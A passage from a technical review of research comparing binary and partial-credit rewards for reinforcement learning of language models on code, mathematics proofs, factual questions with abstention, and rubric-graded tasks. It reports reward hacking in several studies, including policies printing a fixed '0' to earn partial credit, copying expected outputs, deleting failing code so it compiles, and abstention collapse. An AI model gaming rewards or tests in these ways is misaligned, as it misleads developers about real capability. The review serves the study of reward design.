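| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The first model learned faster from the pass-rate reward early in its GRPO run, but the binary run caught up. Under RLOO the early lead was smaller. By the end, pass@1 was about the same in three of the four pairs and lower with the pass-rate reward in the fourth. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four, by about 2 points.

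A gap of 2 points is small for a test of this size. In the first pair, the binary run solved 15 held-out problems that the pass-rate run missed, and the pass-rate run solved 8 that the binary run missed. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. The binary run did better in all four pairs, but the pairs share the same test problems, so they aren't independent evidence. The results make a large benefit from the pass-rate reward unlikely in this setting, and they are weaker evidence that this reward does harm.

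The pass-rate reward also didn't help the first model solve problems that were otherwise out of reach. For 97% of the training problems, either both runs solved the problem in at least one attempt or neither did. The pass-rate run solved 45 problems that the binary run missed, and the binary run solved 52 that the pass-rate run missed.

Mistral saw a similar pattern when it trained its reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that a reward proportional to the share of tests passed sped up training and cut discarded data to a third, because fewer groups of answers had tied rewards. After 250 steps, however, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower than with the binary reward. The model's answers also lengthened more slowly. The report suggests that partial rewards may give a false signal to incorrect solutions.

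### Why the extra signal led nowhere

In the groups that did not tie, 47% of the rollouts had a pass-rate score strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass-rate reward isn't really graded because programs tend to pass all of a problem's tests or none.

They then checked whether the updates moved the policy towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and 392 problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. For each problem, they obtained a fully correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. When they made one small update based on the 16 failed rollouts, the correct program's probability barely changed on average. When they added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group, the probability rose noticeably under either reward.

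In these groups the binary reward produces no update, so the pass-rate reward did no worse, but its updates made almost no measured progress towards a correct program. The test tracks only one correct program per problem, written by another model, so it might miss an update towards a different correct solution. It also covers only a single small step, so it doesn't measure the cumulative effect of many steps.

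Li and colleagues examined individual rollouts and found that some pushed the policy towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out. To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one and name the main error. Some programs used the right method and needed only a small fix. Others used a different algorithm, were too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to pass many tests.

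Of the 392 problems, 318 had both failed programs with a wrong approach and failed programs that were nearly right. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly right one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a nearly right one had a negative advantage, so the update made the wrong approach more likely and the nearly right one less likely.

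One of the paper's examples asks for a program that takes a grid of whole numbers and replaces each number with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12345. One rollout produced a program that multiplied all the numbers into an enormous integer and divided it by each number in turn. This works on small grids but runs out of time on large ones, and the program passed 84% of the tests. Another rollout's program was closer to the efficient solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The slow program therefore got the higher pass-rate reward, although fixing it would mean starting again with a different method.

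Unlike the comparison of rewards, this diagnosis depends on a judge, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompts and a second judge, GPT-5.4. The 36.5% figure held up well, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%, but the 57.4% figure fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% in the seven other versions. Conflicting pushes are therefore common but probably affect a minority of problems.

If the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, a reward could try to measure closeness directly. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, give a failed attempt up to half credit depending on how similar its code is to that of successful attempts in the same group. Their method raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.8% to 51.3%, but it also changed two other parts of the training.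 The method gives no partial credit when every attempt in the group fails, which is when a binary reward most needs supplementing.

### Correcting for the number of easy tests

A test suite usually contains many easy tests and few hard ones. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of competition programming problems. Before training, on 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for the model, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed each one. The pass rate on such problems depends mostly on tests that the model already passes most of the time.

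Giving hard tests more weight did no better than the plain pass rate when Li and colleagues tried it. They approximated the reward Xiaomi used for its model MiMo, which grouped tests by difficulty and gave credit for each part of the problem solved. Because Xiaomi had not published the key details, they sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard thirds and gave the harder thirds more weight. Training with this reward gave 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16.

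Wang and colleagues argue that weighting by difficulty is not enough because the easy tests still win by sheer number. Their method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

weight = e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a pass rate near ρ)

Here ρ is the share of programs in the group that pass the test, and the count in the denominator is smoothed. In effect, a hundred near-identical easy tests together carry the weight of one test.

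In one worked example, a problem has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hard tests weighted up | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

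Only VeRPO's weights put B ahead. B's lead is less clearly deserved than the example suggests, because a program that fails half of the easy tests may have serious faults. The method rests on the assumption that progress on hard tests is a better sign of a useful approach than progress on easy ones.

VeRPO adds this calibrated score to a binary reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make up to four attempts at each problem, seeing the test results after each one. The table shows pass@1 percentages on the two competition benchmarks. The second row shows results without partial credit but with VeRPO's other training changes, such as not dividing by the spread of rewards and giving a smaller reward for a solution that takes more attempts.

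| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Binary, with VeRPO's other changes | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Raw pass rate only | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Raw pass rate plus binary | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Hard tests weighted up, plus binary | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Calibrated score only | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Calibrated score plus binary | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The reported gain on Codeforces is 8.8 points, from 31.6 to 40.4. Calibrated partial credit accounts for nearly 6 of those points, and the other changes for about 3. The raw pass rate did worse than either binary version when used alone, and it added only about a point when combined with a binary reward. Giving hard tests more weight without correcting for their number added almost nothing. These three results agree with those of Li and colleagues, who did not try correcting for the number of tests.

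VeRPO also improved final performance. On Codeforces, the VeRPO and GRPO runs were about equal for the first 50 steps, then separated from around step 80, and VeRPO was still ahead when training ended. Li and colleagues found the reverse pattern for the raw pass rate. VeRPO's average gain over binary GRPO across six benchmarks was 3.1 points when the policy had several attempts per problem, but only 1.3 points when it had a single attempt, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

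### Problems the model has never solved

Partial credit should help most when the policy never succeeds, because a binary reward then gives it nothing to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories, so solutions could not have been in any model's training data. In one family of problems, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours and reject the others.

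Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with the binary reward made no progress. Training with the pass-rate reward raised the share of tests passed for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues then tried switching from the pass-rate reward to the binary reward after about 100 steps. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed all tests, but then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

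The warm-up probably worked by making success rare instead of practically impossible. Each step sampled 768 programs. If one program in a thousand is fully correct, about half of the steps contain at least one success, and GRPO gives a lone success in its group a very large advantage. Partial credit was needed only to reach that point, after which the binary reward was enough. The pass-rate reward alone may have stalled for the reason Li and colleagues identify, which is that a factory can sort many tapes correctly without following the right rule. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot gives the correct result for every tape that should be rejected.

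Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sudden rise with a larger model, Nemotron-14B. On another family of problems, which Qwen3-4B could occasionally solve from the start, the warm-up made learning faster and steadier. The warm-up failed on a harder family, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed every test.

Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule on their first model, with 256 steps of pass-rate reward followed by 512 steps of binary reward. The model reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, almost exactly the same as with binary reward throughout. The switch seems to have removed the small disadvantage of the pass-rate reward without adding any benefit.

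The most likely reason is the difference in starting success rate. With the binary reward alone, the model of Li and colleagues learned to solve 77% of its training problems at least once, so it had many successes to learn from. The warm-up in DELTA allowed a policy with no successes to start learning.

The type of task probably matters too. All 742 training problems in the DELTA experiment are variations on one puzzle, so a policy that learns the trick on one problem can use it on the others. Competition problems require many different algorithms, so learning to solve one may not help much with others. This could explain why the pass-rate reward didn't help much even with the remaining 23% of problems.

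A third possibility is that Li and colleagues' run was too short to show a late jump, although nothing in the learning curves suggests one was coming. The binary stage of their run covered each problem about 9 times, whereas the policy in DELTA went through its problems about 29 times after the switch before its success rate rose sharply. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

A policy can also get its first success in other ways. Sun and colleagues got the same policy to master the tape puzzles by training it first on easier puzzles and then on a related family about matching patterns. A different family of similar difficulty, about reading the tape as a number, didn't help, so this approach depends on choosing the right intermediate puzzles. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages and added advice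 to the prompt. For Fortran and OCaml, another model wrote the advice after seeing examples of faulty programs. A starting accuracy of 0.09% was then enough for the binary reward to work.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, gives advice that fits these results. It recommends a binary reward when the model already succeeds sometimes, and a graded one when every attempt fails, provided developers guard against the model gaming it.

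### Credit for programs that merely run

Some developers give credit for earlier signs of progress, such as a program that runs without crashing. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B and Lua, giving 1 to a program that passed every test and 0.2 to one that ran to the end but printed a wrong answer.

The policy learned to collect the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" answer and writing a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out Codeforces problems, two runs with partial credit scored 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the binary reward. The gap was smaller on LiveCodeBench, where they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. Some of the LiveCodeBench gap may be due to chance, since two repeat runs without partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

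A short calculation shows why this happened. A program that prints "0" earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose a real attempt succeeds with probability p, and half of the failed attempts crash. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − p)

which exceeds 0.2 only if p is above 11%. On harder problems, printing a constant pays better than trying. The incentive is therefore worst on the problems for which developers want partial credit in the first place. As the policy gives up on those problems, it also stops producing the rare successes from which it could learn. The stalling theorem describes a similar trap, in which a common mediocre answer crowds out a rare good one.

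Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt. The policy then tended to copy the expected outputs into its program. *What Broke & Why* recommends trying a reward on handmade good, bad and nearly correct answers before training, because a faulty reward looks like a failure to learn. A program that prints "0" would be easy to include.

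Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use an even more generous scale, on which a program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running and 0.6 for printing anything. They report encouraging results, but their evaluation used only 20 prompts, and the best model passed at least one test on only one of them. They also ran no comparison with a binary reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the scale helps.

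### Long software tasks

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, but many developers want agents that work on a large codebase over dozens of steps. Full success is often rarer there and each attempt takes more compute, so tied groups waste more of it.

The best result for partial credit comes from *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), which trained agents on tasks with many turns. A graded reward, spread evenly over the turns, gave a success rate 5.2 percentage points higher than a binary reward. On a second measure, based on individual checks, the graded reward improved the agent in four of five runs, while the binary reward left it worse than before training in four of five. The graded reward's estimated advantage on this measure was 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). The evaluation covered only 95 pairs of task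 and training run.

The same study also rounded the graded reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), which kept 96% of its advantage over the binary reward. Partial credit therefore seems to have helped by breaking ties among failed attempts, and the finer distinctions between them hardly mattered. A developer may need only one reliable intermediate level between failure and full credit.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, tested a reward with the same three levels on a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and found almost no difference in final accuracy from a binary reward. The agent had to repair code that failed to compile. It received 0.5 if the code compiled and 1 if a judge also found the repair equivalent to the developer's own. The binary reward rewarded only a correct repair. They continued training from the same checkpoint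 with each reward, and the graded run reached 48.0% and the binary run 47.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 400. More of the binary run's attempts ended abnormally, for example by reaching the step limit. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained for 239 steps with graded rewards, so the experiment shows only that partial credit added little to accuracy after that warm-up.

In another experiment, any code that compiled received full reward. The compile rate rose sharply and then fell back, and the share of correct repairs did not improve. An agent can make code compile by deleting the part that causes the error, so it needs another incentive to make a real repair.

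On existing codebases, where most tests pass before the agent starts, the raw pass rate also penalizes damage much more than it rewards progress. A bug fix might turn a handful of tests from failing to passing, while one careless edit can break hundreds. *CodeLift* (2026) grouped related tests into families and counted a family as passed only if all its tests passed. Under the raw pass rate, patches that broke more families than they fixed changed the reward 3.7 times as much, on average, as patches that fixed more than they broke. With a reward based on families, the ratio was about 1.1. An agent trained on the raw pass rate could therefore learn to change as little as possible.

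*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) handles old and new behaviour separately. Its reward is the share of requested checks that the agent passes, but it drops to zero if any previously passing test now fails. An agent that passes 3 of 12 requested checks gets 0.25. Leaving the code untouched earns nothing unless some of the requested checks already pass. The drawback is that an agent that passes all 12 but breaks one old test also gets nothing.

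Partial credit for a failure can also exceed the reward for a success. In an audit of 4,352 attempts by agents working in a computer terminal, *Terminal-RSI* (2026) found that failed attempts earned half of the total reward. The reward grew with the number of checks passed and had no upper limit or bonus for finishing, so 158 failures scored 1 or more. The fix was to score every failure below 1 and every success at least 1. Under GRPO, this cap matters mainly in groups that contain a success. When every attempt fails, training still reinforces whichever failure passed the most checks.

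## Mathematics and factual questions: credit for reasoning and for admitting ignorance

A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem covers only the last line, whereas unit tests run the whole program. The check therefore gives full reward to a right answer reached by invalid reasoning. It also gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, the same as a confident mistake. Researchers have tried to fix both problems with more detailed rewards. The experiments on admitting ignorance are better controlled, because most studies of reasoning changed the grader as well as the amount of detail in the reward.

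### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list six kinds of flawed solution that end in a right answer. One example is crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. They found these kinds by having annotators read the work of a small model trained with a binary correctness reward. Sometimes the model tested a rule on a few numbers and then treated it as true for all, or divided by a variable without ruling out zero. The strangest kind is the miracle step, where a derivation goes wrong and the correct result then appears with no justification.

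Memorization may explain some of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely guesses included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but a binary reward would reinforce a memorized answer as strongly as a derived one.

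They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on about 9,000 problems, using proximal policy optimization. In one run, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the other run, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with points for steps such as verifying a property or linking it to the conclusion. A small judge model, trained to reproduce Gemini's scores, graded the whole solution from 0 to 10.

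The main measure was verified pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of k attempts has both the right answer and valid reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% with the binary reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about 11. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across the test sets. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

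Most of the AIME gain came from the rubric-trained model finding the right answer to more problems, whether or not its reasoning was sound, rather than from better reasoning behind the same answers. The gap between ordinary and verified pass@1024 shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that ordinary pass@1024 rose from about 58% to 84%.

A comparison with human annotators suggests that the evaluation did not favour the rubric run, even though Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the judge's training data and verified the results. Gemini approved 9 of 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, and 8 of those 9 came from the binary run. Even rare mistakes add up over 1,024 attempts, but these would have helped the binary run more.

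The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Besides being graded instead of pass/fail, the new reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer and came from a judge instead of a checker. A third run that gave 1 for a perfect ten from the judge and 0 for anything less would have separated the effect of the graded scale from the other two changes. That pass/fail version might well have worked, because the judge was best at spotting flawed solutions when the researchers treated every score below ten as a fail, though even then 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were flawed. The results support grading the reasoning, but they don't show that partial credit is needed to do it.

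### Grading proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and no program can reliably check a proof written in ordinary prose. DeepSeek had avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero because it feared reward hacking, but it built one for proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

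The judge was also trained with partial credit. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs that models had written for a pool of 17,503 competition problems. The judge then learned to match those scores through reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's, so a score one level off earned half credit.

This left a loophole, because a judge could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to rate whether the flaws named in a review were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first judge's reward by that rating. The second judge's average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first judge's scores remained as accurate as before.

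The policy has to write a proof and then grade it. Provided it keeps to the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score depends on how close the policy's own mark is to the judge's and on whether the faults it identifies are real. A worthless proof earns nothing if the policy rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the policy correctly identifies what is wrong. A proof with minor errors earns at most 0.50 if the policy rates it perfect and at most 0.62 if the self-assessment is accurate. Accurate self-assessment therefore raises the reward even when the policy can't find a proof, though finding one raises it much more.

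As the policy improved, its errors became harder to spot, so DeepSeek kept retraining the judge on new proofs. To label these proofs, it collected many independent reviews of each one and used the second judge to discard unfounded objections. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no objection passed, the proof received 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

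The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts, not the model's own judge, graded these proofs. The model needed extensive search to produce them, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. The results show that a trained judge can support reinforcement learning on proofs, but Shao and colleagues report no run without the middle score, so it is unclear whether half credit helped.

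Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid the need for a judge. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A pass/fail reward therefore covers the reasoning as well as the result, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem. But when the theorems are hard, this reward can be as sparse as a pass/fail reward for code.

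### A rubric as a reward and as a hint

Some science questions fall between exact-answer problems and full proofs because they have a known answer but take several steps. For these, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, use a rubric both to grade attempts and to guide revision. Their method, RGR-GRPO, samples seven rollouts per question, and a judge grades them against a rubric that OpenAI's model o3 wrote from a worked solution. If none of the seven meets every criterion, the policy is given its best attempt and the criteria that attempt failed, and writes an improved version, which becomes the eighth rollout in the group.

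The paper reports average relative gains over a binary reward of 7.0% in mathematics (4.6 percentage points), 5.4% in physics (3.4), 8.4% in chemistry (3.6) and 6.6% in general reasoning (2.9). The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of the two models.

| Subject | Binary reward | Rubric reward | Rubric reward and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.4 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
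| Physics | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Chemistry | 42.7 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| General reasoning | 44.2 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| All twelve benchmarks | 52.3 | 53.7 | 55.8 |

The rubric reward accounts for 1.4 of the 3.5 points gained overall, and the hints for the other 2.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward accounts for a smaller share, 0.7 of 2.6 points. The hints differ from partial credit because a failed criterion can give the policy the correct intermediate result.

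Even the 1.4-point difference does not isolate the effect of partial credit, because the two rewards came from different graders. The binary reward came from Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical answers, while the rubric reward came from a judge model, Qwen3-32B. The training questions also covered subjects such as finance and social science, where such a program may reject correct answers that are worded differently. In another run, the same judge gave a graded score by comparing each answer with a reference, without a rubric. That run averaged 52.7%, so the rubric itself added about one point. Differences this small could be due to chance.

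Credit for the reasoning process made little difference to scores, which were 53.7% with the full rubric and 53.5% with only factual criteria. However, this was a poor test of whether such credit improves reasoning, because Bi and colleagues gave full reward to any answer that met all the factual criteria, regardless of its reasoning, and their benchmarks checked only final answers. A model that stopped using miracle steps would therefore have raised neither its reward nor its benchmark score.

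In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents. They compared it with the model before training, so the result is little evidence of how well a pass/fail reward would have worked.

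### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They compare this to a student bluffing on an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Under pass/fail grading, a guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

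Their argument is mainly about benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". But the argument applies equally to rewards. Suppose a group contains one lucky guess, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under a binary reward, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three −0.58, so the policy learns to abstain less.

The simplest remedy is a three-level reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the same group, "I don't know" now gets an advantage of +0.30, while each wrong answer gets −0.90. The expected reward for answering is

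p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above 50%. A harsher penalty raises the bar. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering pays only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the question, as some human exams do.

This is partial credit in another form. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A right answer is then worth 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" λ/(1 + λ). Unlike most rubric weights, the credit for abstaining has a precise meaning, because it equals the confidence threshold above which the policy should answer. If abstaining earns half credit, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

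### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the binary and three-level rewards in otherwise identical training, which isolates the effect of the middle level. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. The models could read retrieved documents in some runs and had to answer from memory in others. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. The models abstained on the rest.

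| Model and setting | Before training | Binary reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Training with the binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the guessing argument. Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward cut wrong answers by 29 to 58 points but also lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. In three of the four settings, the model trained with the three-level reward gave slightly fewer right answers than before training.

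With the three-level reward, Llama with documents gave 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, which is almost certainly true in medicine or law but may not be for a quiz.

As expected, Llama abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit. With credits of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the threshold calculated above is 25%, 50% and 75%, and Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions, respectively. Wei and colleagues also tried a two-level reward that gave full marks for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed 256 times before training. Llama's average rate of wrong answers with documents fell from 47.7% to 38.3%, still twice the rate with the three-level reward. One likely reason is that the list of unanswerable questions was fixed in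 advance, while the model kept learning.

### When the policy stops answering

The sums above assume that the policy can decide separately for each question whether to abstain. In training, however, an update that makes abstaining more likely on one question tends to make it more likely on others. *KARL* (2026) calls the result an "abstention trap". It finds that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training, and they all push the policy towards abstaining. Once the policy abstains in every rollout, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward and learning stops.

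Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse this collapse mathematically. It can occur when answering everything would lose points on average and the policy's decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. The policy then drifts towards refusing everything, and its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't help, because its effect weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

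When answers become so rare that a group of responses contains only one, GRPO's scaling gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, whatever the penalty. The confidence threshold for answering then falls back to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the developer wants answers only above 82% confidence, but training encourages them above 50%.

Training doesn't always lead to this collapse. The Qwen model in *TruthRL* was wrong far more often than right when it answered from memory, yet after training it still answered about a third of the questions. A penalty can also fail by having no effect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, varying only the penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything would earn an average reward of zero at a penalty of 2.34.

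| Penalty, relative to break-even | Confidence needed | Share of problems abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

None of these runs produced a model that abstained on hard problems and answered easy ones. At 1.25 times break-even, the model's accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering almost everything. At four times break-even, accuracy rose to about 80%, short of the required 90%, and the model abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. The outcome depended on whether the model became accurate enough before it learned to abstain.

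Several methods adjust the credit for abstaining instead of keeping it constant. *TIAR* (2026) varies it with the difficulty of the question, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 50%, the credit and the expected reward for answering are both 0, so the break-even point stays the same and only the incentives on either side of it get stronger. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, first sets the credit according to the model's estimated ability on each question. It then lowers the credit when the agent refuses too often and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

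### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose a different solution. The policy answers every question and states how confident it is, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to do the first part. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

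If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Some other scoring rules lack this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the policy could get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose.

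Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and separately on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
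| HotpotQA, binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, although an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The RLCR models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence score, but this explains only a little of the improvement. Asking the HotpotQA model trained with binary rewards for the same analysis reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

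The study therefore isolates the effect of the graded term fairly well, but that term grades the stated confidence, not the answer. A wrong answer never earns more than 0, however close it is to correct. The Brier term breaks ties when every rollout in a group is wrong, but this trains the policy to state lower confidence, not to solve the problem.

Stated confidence also lets the developer choose the threshold after training, whereas a fixed penalty commits the model to one balance between caution and coverage. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises this objection to fixed penalties and trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. The model answers or abstains on its own, so the developer doesn't need a separate system to filter its answers.

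## Training in fields where no program can check the answer

Rewards for accurately stating confidence still require a known right answer. A treatment plan or literature review may have several good versions with little in common, so developers have a judge score it against a rubric. In the main experiments of this kind, the model scored higher after training, but the cause is harder to establish because no experiment included a pass/fail run. They compared rubrics with plain ratings, preference models, imitation of good answers, or only the model before training.

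### How rubrics are written

Experts are the obvious choice to write rubrics, but their time is expensive, and a training set may need several times as many rubrics as HealthBench has. They can save effort by writing criteria that apply to many prompts. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this for creative writing and empathy in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, where experts chose broad qualities such as a genuine connection with the user and real insight.

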